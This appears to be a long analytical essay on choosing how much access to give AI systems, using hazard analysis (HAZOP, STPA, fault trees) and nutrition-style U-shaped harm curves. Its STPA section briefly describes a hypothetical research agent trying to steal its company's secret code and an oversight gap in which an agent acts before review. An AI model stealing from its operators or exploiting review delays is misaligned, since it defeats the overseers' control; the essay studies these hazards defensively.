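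As development speeds up, total risk can first fall and then rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish dangers that last as long as a society stays at a given stage of technology, such as existing nuclear arsenals, from dangers created by each new experiment. Suppose that at today's speed the lasting dangers contribute 20 units of risk and the experiments 5. Going twice as fast halves the time spent at each stage, so the lasting dangers contribute 10. If the yearly risk from experiments grows with the square of the speed, they also contribute 10, since four times the yearly risk lasts half as long. The total falls from 25 to 20. Doubling the speed again brings the total back to 25, with 5 from lasting dangers and 20 from experiments. Stopping is the worst choice, because the lasting dangers then never end.

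The revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate at the bottom of this curve, where risk is lowest, is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, as in the example. Nobody can estimate the real curve from history, because no civilisation-ending catastrophe has happened yet. The argument also concerns technology as a whole. Giving one military a dangerous new system doesn't speed up vaccines or diplomacy, so it may raise risk even if faster general progress would lower it.

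### Safety measures that postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would get her higher without preventing the fall, so a kind bystander should refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk:

1. An AI system will at some point have a serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
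2. The more powerful the system is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the system at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

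Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure. Suppose that a system with no safeguards soon fails and kills 10,000 people, while a safeguarded one would kill a million if it failed later. A safeguard that only delays the failure makes the outcome a hundred times worse. If the safeguard also lowers the chance of failure to 50%, expected deaths are 500,000, and at 0.5% they are 5,000. In this example, expected deaths rise and then fall as safety improves, and the safeguard is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of failure below 1%.

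Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a very powerful system can be made this safe. Safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and even a brief period when danger exceeds safety could be disastrous. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't make failure certain. The threshold also depends on how fast the damage grows. If the later failure would kill only 20,000 people, a safeguard that cut the chance of failure to 40% would be enough.

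Supporters of mitigation reject the second premise and try to limit the damage when a system fails. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that mitigation may change when failures happen, which can raise the expected damage. For example, if damage grows with the square of a system's power, a certain failure at a power of 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure at 3 or 7 does 29 on average. They concede, however, that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles fixed to a rock face that help a climber get higher and that she can grab if she falls.

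The holists count the harm from all the failures, not only the first. In one example from the paper, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first attack that succeeds is larger, but fewer people die in total. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI failures may not be independent of each other as these attacks are, since an early failure might prompt people to prevent a later one. They accept that the overall effect is then complicated. This is a substantial concession because, under premise 2, the size of the first failure is a guide to the whole outcome.

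Other holists expect a larger first failure to teach people more. Critics reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But this assumes that lessons from one climb don't improve the next, which is the point in dispute. Benefits before the failure can matter too. If a safeguarded system saves 50,000 lives a year for 20 years, the lives saved equal the deaths in a final accident that kills a million people, but no number of lives saved this way could justify an accident that kills everyone.

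The third premise assumes that the system keeps gaining power until it fails. If its power is capped, a safeguard that delays failure need not make the failure more harmful. Cappelen and colleagues leave the possibility of such restraint to future work, and list bans on some research and limits on hardware among the policies their argument might support. A deployer could therefore accept the argument and still install the safeguard, as long as the deployer didn't also give the system more authority.

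The paper offers no data on whether deployers show this restraint. One could check by comparing an AI system's permissions before and after its deployer adds a safeguard. Comparing them before and after an upgrade would similarly test Choi's assumption that exposure grows with capability.

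## How hazard analysis looks for too much as well as too little

Comparing permissions before and after an upgrade would show how deployers behave in general, but a hospital about to install an AI system has to find the dangers in its own plan before anyone gets hurt. Engineers have long done this for chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and some of their methods require the analyst to consider what happens when there is too much of something as well as too little.

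### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a design and imagines each part departing from what the designers intended. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s for industries such as chemicals. The team combines a parameter, such as a vessel's temperature, with a guide word, such as "more", then works out what could make the vessel too hot, what would happen next and what would prevent it. With "less", the team does the same for a vessel that is too cold. Other guide words include "no", "reverse", "early" and "late".

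*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the method to a robotic walker that helps frail people stand up. One condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is somewhere else, and may fall. Standing up has nine such conditions, so six guide words produce 54 deviations for a single task. Guiochet warns that the number of deviations can become unmanageable, and that the results depend on the team's skill and on which parameters it chooses.

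The same procedure works for granting AI access. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) studied a system under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A doctor makes the final decision. Suppose a hospital lets a similar system read patients' records and order blood tests by itself.

| Part of the grant | "Less" | "More" |
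|---|---|---|
| Records the system can read | It misses an infection because it can't see the latest laboratory results | An intruder who takes over the system can copy the records of every patient |
| Tests it can order | A sick baby waits until a doctor is free | Healthy babies lose blood to needless tests, and the laboratory falls behind |
| Wards it covers | Babies on other wards get no early warning | Alarms go to nurses who have had no training in the system |

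"More" here means more than the designers intended, which may not be the same as more than the hospital can use well. If the designers intended the system to read every record in the hospital, a team looking for "more" access will find nothing wrong. "Less" is then a better guide word. If the team imagines the system without adult patients' records and can't think of anything that would go wrong, the design probably gives the system too much access.

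*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a test, based on guide words, for people who approve AI systems. They would have 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine a system using a list that includes "wrong level" and find objections that nobody has recorded. They would also have to predict how the risks would change if, for example, the capacity of the system's overseers halved. An administrator who had thought only about what happens when the AI breaks down would probably do badly.

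### Four ways a decision can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines decisions instead of parameters. Mylius (2025) explains the steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system. For each action a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe and looks for why each might happen. The table does this for the hospital's decision to let the sepsis system order tests.

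| How the decision could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The hospital doesn't give the authority | At night, a sick baby's test waits for the only doctor on duty |
| The hospital gives it, and this does harm | The laboratory already has a backlog, and tests prompted by false alarms delay urgent ones |
| The timing or order is wrong | The authority starts before nurses know how to cancel a test |
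| The duration is wrong | The authority continues after an update makes false alarms more common, or ends while the night shift still depends on it |

Unlike the HAZOP table, this one always specifies the circumstances. The same authority is too little on a night with one doctor and too much on a day when the laboratory is overloaded. The last step is to ask why the hospital might make the mistake. For example, it might leave the authority in place after an update because the supplier never told the ward about the update. The remedy would be to suspend the authority after every update until somebody has checked the false-alarm rate.

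A hospital can also grant more authority than it realises. Rismani and colleagues point out that an alarm meant as advice can in effect control doctors if the hospital requires them to act on it. They also find that retraining, updates or wider use can cause harm by changing what an AI does faster than the safeguards around it change. Conventional STPA doesn't usually consider this source of harm because it deals with systems whose abilities are fixed.

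### STPA on frontier AI

Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's secret code. The company's safety team can shut the agent down, but the team could fail to do this during a theft, do it when there was no theft, do it too late, or keep the agent off long after solving the problem. The first and third mistakes leave the agent with too much freedom to act, while the other two deprive the company of useful work.

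Whether an analyst follows up both kinds of mistake depends on the list of losses. Mylius lists lost research productivity, but in his demonstration he follows up only the theft of intellectual property. The four unsafe actions he examines in detail all make theft easier, and he doesn't analyze the needless shutdown any further. Similarly, a hospital that listed only data breaches as losses would find many reasons to restrict its sepsis system and none to extend it.

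Mylius found causes of failure, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown, that were missing from an earlier safety argument for the same scenario. That argument was only a sketch, so his findings don't show how much STPA would add to a thorough one. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a software service. According to the study, finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

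Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes that a process has a clear purpose and that no part of the system will work against its operators. Their eight hazards include an AI with more permissions than its task requires and an AI working on a problem beyond what anyone has validated it for.

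They also list a hazard in which safeguards don't match the AI's actual capability or autonomy. From it they derive a rule, SC-4a, that safeguards must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model at all times. A companion rule requires a company that finds a mismatch to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI to what they can cover. Together, the rules limit a company's use of AI to what it can control, which is close to a limit based on absorptive capacity.

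But SC-4a sets no minimum. A company that switched its AI off would satisfy it, as would one whose safeguards were so strict that the AI could do nothing useful. The wider analysis also counts shutting down an AI that is working normally as an unsafe action, and gives a safety team's overreaction to an earlier failure as one possible cause.

SC-4a is also hard to apply literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that neither AI capability nor people's ability to control it has an agreed measure on a single scale, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Time is easier to compare. Carlucci and colleagues report that human review begins about 30 minutes after an agent finishes an interaction, so an agent that keeps taking one action a minute could take 30 more before review begins. Another of Carlucci and colleagues' rules would require the company to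 slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they don't say how likely any of the hazards are. Their method also isn't designed to choose the size of a grant. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that their STPA framework addresses only how people might lose control of more capable systems once they exist, not whether those systems should be deployed.

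### Raising one thing at a time to its maximum

Probabilistic risk assessment adds estimates of how likely and how severe each accident would be. Nuclear engineers use it to calculate the chance of damage to a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends it to AI, where there are few past accidents to count. Assessors therefore place each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, instead of giving an exact probability.

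Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of competence, in which an AI succeeds at something people don't want, from hazards of incompetence, in which it fails at something they do want. If the hospital told its sepsis system to miss no infections, a competent system might test every baby every hour, while an incompetent one might miss a baby with unusual symptoms. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and consider these harder to foresee, because testers usually check whether a system does its job, not what else it could do.

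This distinction concerns the AI, not how much authority it is given. If a hospital lets a poor system order treatment for every patient, the system does harm through incompetence, but the hospital's mistake was giving it too much authority. Wisakanto and colleagues allow for such combinations and tell assessors to look for them.

Their main tool for exploring larger grants is bottleneck analysis. The assessor raises one aspect of the system, such as its reasoning, its knowledge of medicine or its access to records, to its "maximum plausible level" and holds everything else fixed. This is a sensible way to find dangers that appear only in very capable AIs, but if harm peaks at a middle level, testing the extremes will miss the worst case.

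Suppose the hospital lets an AI act without supervision in a share of cases equal to its accuracy, *c*, which seems prudent because staff trust a better system more often. The AI then makes unsupervised mistakes in *c* × (1 − *c*) of all cases, which is 0% at zero accuracy, 25% at 50% accuracy and about 5% at 95% accuracy. An assessor who checked only zero and 95% accuracy would underestimate the worst case by a factor of about five. If she kept the share of unsupervised cases fixed while raising accuracy, she would find no peak, because mistakes would fall steadily.

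Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to cover the extremes, to find the levels at which new kinds of harm become possible, and to examine aspects in pairs. An assessor who considered accuracy and supervision together might well discover the problem, but only if she looked for harm that disappears at higher levels as well as harm that first appears there.

Adding a few tests in the middle may not be enough. In Qi and Wang's model, the output of a worker who overrates her AI drops when the AI's success rate reaches around 30%, because she stops reviewing its work at that point. Tests at 0%, 20%, 50% and 90% would miss this drop and suggest that a stronger AI always helps. An assessor would do better to find out at which success rates people change their behaviour and test there than to space the tests evenly.

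### Fault trees in which a working part can do harm

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. In a coherent tree, repairing a component never makes the system more dangerous. For example, if a pump and its backup must both fail before a reactor overheats, repairing either one can't make overheating more likely.

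A fault tree is non-coherent if a failure can sometimes make the system safer. This usually requires a NOT gate, which represents an event that doesn't happen. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) explains that a component in such a tree can contribute to an accident by working. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes these trees as less common but sometimes unavoidable, and advises analysts to check how their software handles them.

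An AI system that can both prevent and cause harm needs a non-coherent tree. Suppose that a patient comes to harm in either of two ways:

- the AI is absent AND the patient needed it (probability *n*);
- the AI is present AND its operator isn't ready to use it safely (probability 1 − *r*).

Risk is therefore *n* without the AI and 1 − *r* with it. The table sets *n* to 0.3, and its last two columns assume that a patient's need for the AI is independent of the operator's readiness.

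| Chance that the operator is ready (*r*) | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Patients the AI saves from harm | Patients the AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 35% |

The same AI cuts risk by 20 percentage points in a hospital with well-prepared operators and raises it by 20 points in one where half aren't ready. It breaks even at *r* = 0.7, or 1 − *n*, where it saves 21% of all patients from harm and harms another 21% who would otherwise have been safe. If the analyst left out the second branch because safety equipment normally helps, the tree would show the AI cutting risk from 30% to zero in every hospital.

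Engineers use importance measures to decide which parts of a system matter most. The Birnbaum measure is the change in the chance of an accident when one event goes from not happening to happening. For the event "the AI is present", it is

(1 − r) − n.

This is −0.2 when *r* is 0.9, zero when *r* is 0.7 and +0.2 when *r* is 0.5. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) holds that a sensible importance measure should never be negative, which is reasonable in a coherent system, where a failure can't reduce risk. Here, the hospital needs the sign to decide whether to install the AI or remove it, because the size alone, 0.2, shows only that the AI matters.

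The 2016 paper recommends using the Birnbaum measure to decide where to spend money on reliability. In this example, following that advice could lead a hospital to train its staff too late. Before the AI is in use, an unprepared operator adds nothing to the risk, so training has an importance of zero. Once it is in use, each percentage-point increase in readiness lowers the risk by one percentage point. The hospital should therefore calculate the importance of training for the system it plans to have, not the one it has now.

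If readiness stays the same however many wards use the AI, the best choice is to install it everywhere or nowhere. But a hospital with one small training team may find that each new ward leaves less training for the others. Suppose that the chance of an unready operator is 0.5*a*, where *a* is the share of wards with AI. The average risk is then

0.3(1 − a) + 0.5a².

Harm follows a U-shaped curve. It starts at 30% with no AI, falls to 25.5% when the AI is on 30% of wards, returns to 30% at 60% of wards and reaches 50% when every ward has it. A grant covering more than 30% of wards is therefore excessive, and one covering more than 60% does more harm than no grant.

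Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees because the method traces accidents to the failure of individual parts and can miss harm that comes from how the parts interact. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI can produce new kinds of failure that nobody put in the tree, and that its inner workings don't divide neatly into components. The hospital example partly avoids these objections because it covers the interaction between the AI and its operator and leaves out how the model works inside, but it still requires someone to know *n* and *r*. With broad risk bands, an assessor might not be able to tell whether the AI helped or harmed. For example, if one band covered everything from 10% to 100%, all the risks in the table would fall into it.

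### Are developers' thresholds one-sided?

Mylius describes frontier developers' safety frameworks as sets of "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take protective measures, specified in advance, if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. As he describes them, the capability thresholds are one-sided, because a company acts when a model can do too much but has no corresponding duty when its users can do too little.

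A single upper threshold is enough to show when stronger protection against catastrophic misuse is needed, because the damage a competent attacker can do always increases with capability. A bridge's weight limit likewise sets a maximum but no minimum. Developers also earn money by supplying capable AI, which gives them a reason to avoid supplying too little, at least to customers who can pay.

The thresholds become misleading if a deployer treats a model below them as safe to use. A threshold on the model alone is the same for the hospital where 90% of operators are ready and the one where 50% are. It can also be too high to catch harm that peaks at a middle level of capability, such as the unsupervised mistakes of an AI that is right half the time. And if protective measures keep the AI out of the well-prepared hospital, patients there still face a 30% risk instead of 10%, which the threshold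 doesn't measure. These are defects when a hospital uses the thresholds to decide how much AI to have, but not when they serve as a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon.

Wisakanto and colleagues instead argue that the frameworks are too weak even as upper limits. They say the frameworks use coarse categories, ignore how capabilities combine, rely mostly on internal evaluation, and treat further scaling as the default instead of something a company has to justify. Better upper thresholds might fix these problems, but adding a lower threshold would not. Mylius suggests that developers use STPA to work out which capabilities need an upper threshold.

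Carlucci and colleagues found another imbalance, in authority. In the public documents they combined, an executive safety team can approve temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit is finished, but they saw no matching power to reduce a model's use. The gap looks narrower in their own table, where the executive can also restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up, though nobody is named to decide whether to pause or restrict a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned this decision internally without publishing it.

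Having nobody in that job is a defect even on the narrowest view of what thresholds are for, since an upper limit does little good unless somebody can enforce it. Deployers can have the same problem. A hospital can check by asking who would have to approve extending the sepsis system to another ward, and who could withdraw it from a ward at three in the morning.

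## How to estimate a two-sided harm curve and set a level of access

Whoever can extend or withdraw an AI system's access still has to decide how much access to give it. Nutrition scientists face a similar question about vitamins and minerals, because people fall ill if they get too little or too much. They have methods for estimating both kinds of harm together, and some of these could work for AI.

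In 2002, the World Health Organization described an acceptable range of oral intake for essential trace elements such as copper. Within this range, few people are at risk of deficiency or toxicity. Deficiencies become more common as intake falls below the range, and toxic effects become more common as it rises above. *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2021) explains that the usual approach to food additives and pesticides doesn't suit these substances because it assumes that zero exposure carries no risk.

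Regulators typically take the largest dose of an additive that did no visible harm, often in animals, and divide it by 100. Hartog and Verhagen (2026), in *Glutamate*, apply this rule to iodine. Human studies found early changes in thyroid function at 1.7 to 1.8 milligrams a day. A hundredth of that is 17 or 18 micrograms, but the adequate intake for adults is 150 micrograms, so anyone who kept to that limit would become deficient. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) instead divided by about 3 and set the upper limit at 600 micrograms.

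Benchmark-dose modelling, a newer method, uses the whole dose-response curve to find the dose that makes a harmful effect slightly more common, for example by 10%. EFSA's *Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods* (More, Benford et al., 2024) says that the method doesn't apply directly to nutrients because both low and high intakes carry risks. The method measures the increase in harm from a starting point of no exposure, where a person who needs the nutrient is already ill. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis et al., 2024) explains that for U-shaped relationships, the aim is instead to find the exposure with the lowest risk.

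### Fitting both sides of the curve for copper

Researchers have done this for copper. *Critical Review of Exposure and Effects* (Taylor, Tsuji and colleagues, 2019) describes an analysis that combined 207 data points on excess copper with 208 on deficiency, from studies of people and animals. Because the studies measured very different effects, such as nausea and liver damage, the analysts ranked every effect on a single severity scale from 0 (no effect) to 6 (death). They estimated how likely each rank was at a given dose and duration.

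The estimated best dose was 0.039 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, or about 2.7 milligrams for an adult weighing 70 kilograms. This is three times the recommended US intake of 0.9 milligrams and about a quarter of the upper limit of 10 milligrams. It minimises the risk of reaching rank 2, the early signs of too much or too little copper. Minimising only the risk of death might have given a different dose.

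An adult who drinks two litres of water a day at the US action level for copper gets almost the same amount. This is weak support for the estimate, although Taylor and colleagues treat it as support. The action level comes from a study of nurses who felt sick after drinking contaminated cocktails, and that study has nothing to do with deficiency.

The data also had gaps. Human studies of drinking water recorded either no effect or a rank 4 effect, with nothing in between. There were no data on excess at rank 5, so the analysts merged the top three ranks. Most animal studies of deficiency tested severe deficiency, and few studies of any kind looked at slight excess or slight deficiency, so the analysts had the least evidence about the bottom of the curve, where the best dose lies.

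No single dose suits everyone. People with Wilson's disease, a rare genetic disorder, accumulate toxic amounts of copper at intakes that other people need. *Guidance for establishing and applying tolerable upper intake levels for vitamins* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) allows a general limit to exclude such groups if protecting them would put the limit far below what most people need. Screening and individual medical care protect them better.

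### What AI lacks

Nobody could yet repeat the copper analysis for AI, partly because AI has no unit of dose. A milligram of copper is the same amount anywhere, but two companies may give the same model very different permissions. Nutrition has a smaller version of this problem when a nutrient comes in more than one chemical form. EFSA sets separate upper limits for two forms of niacin because they have different side effects. Within one organisation, a usable unit might be the number of wards a system covers, the messages it can send in an hour, or the share of cases it decides alone, but these units can't be used to compare the amount of AI in a bank with the amount in a hospital.

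AI also has no common scale of severity. The table shows how a hospital might adapt the copper scale.

| Rank | Copper | Too little AI | Too much AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 1 | Changes within the body's normal range | Staff work harder at busy times | Staff check the AI less at busy times |
| 2 | Early signs of imbalance | Waiting lists start to grow | Staff start approving AI decisions unread |
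| 3 | Disturbed copper metabolism | Patients regularly wait too long | Errors regularly reach patients' records |
| 4 | Serious but reversible harm | A delay makes a patient ill, but she recovers | A wrong treatment makes a patient ill, but she recovers |
| 5 | Irreversible harm | Lasting injury | Lasting injury |
| 6 | Death | Death | Death |

Like nutrition scientists, a hospital could try to act at rank 2 instead of waiting for injuries. But the ranking involves value judgements, especially where the harms differ in kind. A leak of medical records injures nobody physically, and people will disagree about whether it is worse than a month's delay to a hip operation. The EFSA guidance on foods recommends making such judgements with the officials who will use the results. It also recommends reporting numbers of cases and deaths alongside any combined score, because governments had found a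 single score hard to turn into advice.

Finally, data on very large grants are scarce. Nutrition has this problem too. Engle‐Stone, Vosti and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing the risks of high intakes of selected micronutrients*, point out that it would be unethical to run trials designed to poison people, so upper limits usually rely on case reports and observational studies. The same objection applies to giving an AI system dangerous access to a working hospital, though researchers can sometimes use a copy of the records or past cases instead. Models also change within months, so a harm curve for AI may be out of date before researchers finish estimating it.

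### How to test for a U shape

A researcher with data on access (x) and harm might fit the curve

harm = a + bx + cx²

and conclude that harm is U-shaped if c is positive and statistically significant. As in research on foreign aid, the fitted curve can turn even where the real one only levels off. Suppose the true harm is 10/(1 + x), which falls however much access grows. The table compares it with the best-fitting quadratic, 9.43 − 3.97x + 0.5x².

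| Access | True harm | Harm on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.43 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.96 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.07 |

The fitted curve turns upwards at about 4. With enough data, c would be highly significant, and the researcher would warn against access levels that are actually the safest.

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, propose a stricter test. The slope of the fitted curve, b + 2cx, must be significantly negative at the lowest value of x in the data and significantly positive at the highest. They apply the test to data from 29 countries on whether inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer, which would be an upside-down U. The squared term had a t-value of 2.89, but the downward slope among the richest countries had a t-value of only 1.85 (p = 0.03), so the evidence for a turn was weaker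 than the squared term suggested. The turning point was also uncertain, with a 90% interval running from an income of about $1,700 a person to about $14,500.

This test catches turning points too close to the edge of the data, but it still relies on the fitted curve having the right shape. In the table, the fitted slope at an access level of 5 is about +1, so a large enough sample would pass the test even though true harm never rises. Simonsohn makes this objection in *Two-lines* (2017), and in his published paper, *Two Lines*, he reports that quadratic regressions can find a U shape every time in data that only level off.

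Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The relationship counts as U-shaped only if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are significant. In the table, both would slope downwards wherever he divided the data. He chooses the dividing point so that the weaker line gets more data, which makes a real U easier to detect. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope in its own range. A reader found that the test gave false positives about 20% of the time when the data were much noisier in one range than in the other, and Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

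In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) has since used the test to re-analyse a survey in which 188 workers rated how much they used AI and supervisors rated the workers' creativity. The original paper reported that creativity rose with AI use, peaked and then declined. The two-lines test found no significant decline after the peak (p = 0.81). About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, where creativity rose steeply. When Simonsohn left them out, the peak disappeared.

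But the re-analysis doesn't show that heavy use is harmless. Fewer than 10% of the workers (fewer than 19 people) scored 6 or more, so the test could easily have missed a real decline among heavy users. Simonsohn also didn't examine the paper's two experiments.

Neither test suits a relationship that changes direction more than once. Qi and Wang describe a worker who overrates her AI and whose output rises, falls and rises again. Fitting two straight lines to that pattern could miss the fall.

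### What a trial of AI would need

A trial that could find a U-shaped harm curve needs at least three levels of AI capability and a group with no AI. The group without AI makes it possible to tell excess (more harm than at a lower level of capability) from net harm (more harm than with no AI). That group can't count as one of the three levels, because its members differ from the rest in more than capability. For example, they have no new tool to learn and no AI to blame for a mistake. If harm falls and then rises among people who all have AI, those differences can't explain the U shape.

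Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters had this design, but the small dip in correct interview decisions with the middle system could easily have been due to chance. A trial would probably need many more people to settle this. Suppose that people make errors in 20% of cases without AI, 12% with a weak system, 8% with a medium one and 12% with a strong one. The strong system is then excessive but does no net harm. If each person makes one decision, researchers need about 960 people per group, or 3,840 in all, to have at least an 80% chance of detecting both the fall from 12% to 8% and the rise back to 12% (with one-sided tests at the 5% level). Collecting several decisions from each person would reduce this number, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

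The researchers should vary capability while keeping permissions the same, and then vary permissions with the same model. Otherwise they can't tell whether greater capability or greater access caused the harm. They should also measure beforehand how well each participant spots AI errors, since the best level of access probably depends on it. They should count harm to customers or patients as well as to the user, and follow participants long enough to see whether they lose skill.

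### Three deployers with different capacities

Even if researchers overcame these problems and learned every deployer's harm curve, they would still have to decide whether to set one level of access for everybody or a different level for each. For example, suppose three deployers have absorptive capacities of 2, 5 and 8. A deployer with access x and capacity k suffers harm of 10/(1 + x) from having too little access, plus (x − k)² if x exceeds k.

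| | Everyone gets 5 | Everyone gets about 3 | Each gets its own best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to deployer with k = 2 | 10.67 | 3.44 | 3.10 |
| Harm to deployer with k = 5 | 1.67 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Harm to deployer with k = 8 | 1.67 | 2.53 | 1.11 |
| Average harm | 4.67 | 2.83 | 1.95 |

If every deployer's access were set at 5, the average capacity, the weakest deployer's harm would be slightly above 10, which is its harm with no AI. The best shared level is about 3, well below the average, because harm grows quickly once a deployer has more access than it can handle. The best individual levels are 2.4, 5.1 and 8.1. These are slightly above each deployer's capacity because a very small excess prevents more harm than it causes.

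The example also shows how a benchmark dose would mislead. At an access level of about 8.1, the deployer with a capacity of 5 suffers 10% more harm than it would with no AI. A regulator who accepted any level below that could allow more than six times the harm that the deployer would suffer at its best level.

To set individual levels, the person who decides on access has to estimate each deployer's capacity. The next table shows what happens if she makes the same mistake in all three estimates and gives each deployer the level that would be best if her estimates were right.

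| Error in estimated capacity | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 2 too low | 2.82 |
| 1 too low | 2.29 |
| None | 1.95 |
| 1 too high | 2.89 |
| 2 too high | 5.78 |

Overestimating capacity by 2 does more harm than giving everyone 5, while underestimating it by 2 does about as much harm as the best shared level. If her estimates are equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, average harm is 2.59, and individual levels still do less harm than a shared one. If the errors are 2 instead, average harm rises to 4.30, and she would do better to give everyone the same level. Subtracting 1 from every estimate as a safety margin lowers this to 3.0, which is still worse than the shared level. Individual levels do less harm only if she can estimate capacity to within about 1.2 units.

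The formula assumes that harm from excess keeps accelerating, which favors caution. If the AI were a cheap diagnostic tool that saved many lives and could do only limited damage, underestimating capacity would be worse than overestimating it.

### Tiered access and the duties of deployers

Developers of the strongest models already give some customers more access than others. Anthropic gave certain cyber defenders early access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the public version of that model refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI plans to loosen these safeguards for users in its Daybreak programme.

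With just two tiers, a developer can get four-fifths of the improvement that fully individual levels offer over the best shared one. The weakest of the three deployers gets its own best level, the other two share a level of about 5.3, and average harm is 2.12. But putting the weakest deployer in the upper tier by mistake adds 9.1 to its harm, while putting the middle one in the lower tier adds only 1.3. If a developer can't tell which of these two an applicant is, it should allow the applicant into the upper tier only if the chance that it is the weaker one is below about 12%.

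Current tiers mainly separate people the developer trusts from people who might use a model for attacks. That is a reasonable defence against misuse, but a trustworthy deployer may still be unable to check and secure what it gets. The maintainer of radare2 fixed everything that OpenAI's programme found, but another equally honest hobbyist could have no time to fix anything.

A developer also sees only its own products. Engle-Stone and colleagues warn that people can get too much of a nutrient when several uncoordinated programmes each supply a safe amount. A company might likewise buy a manageable number of AI agents from each of five suppliers and end up with more than its staff can supervise.

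The EU's AI Act is meant to raise deployers' capacity instead of limiting their access. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers and deployers to do what they can to make their staff sufficiently AI-literate, taking account of people's training and where they use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Omnibus, that would replace this requirement with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy.

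The Act places heavier duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay gives small companies more time to prepare, but it also lets them expand their use of AI without these duties until then.

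Raising capacity can do more good than rationing access. If training lifted the weakest deployer's capacity from 2 to 5, giving every deployer an access level of 5 would reduce average harm to 1.67, less than the 1.95 that perfect rationing achieves without training. The Act doesn't specify how many decisions one overseer can supervise. A company could appoint a competent overseer and still struggle to control its AI because she has ten times as many cases as she can review. The Act also sets no minimum level of access, so it does nothing for patients whose hospital has too little.

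### Who decides, and who goes without

The most practical objection to setting access by capacity is that nobody knows how to measure capacity accurately. Nutrition programmes sometimes face this problem and treat everybody the same. Engle-Stone and colleagues note that vitamin A programmes target all children between six months and five years, whether or not they are deficient, because staff can't test each child on the spot. When estimates of capacity are poor, it is also better to give all AI deployers the same level of access.

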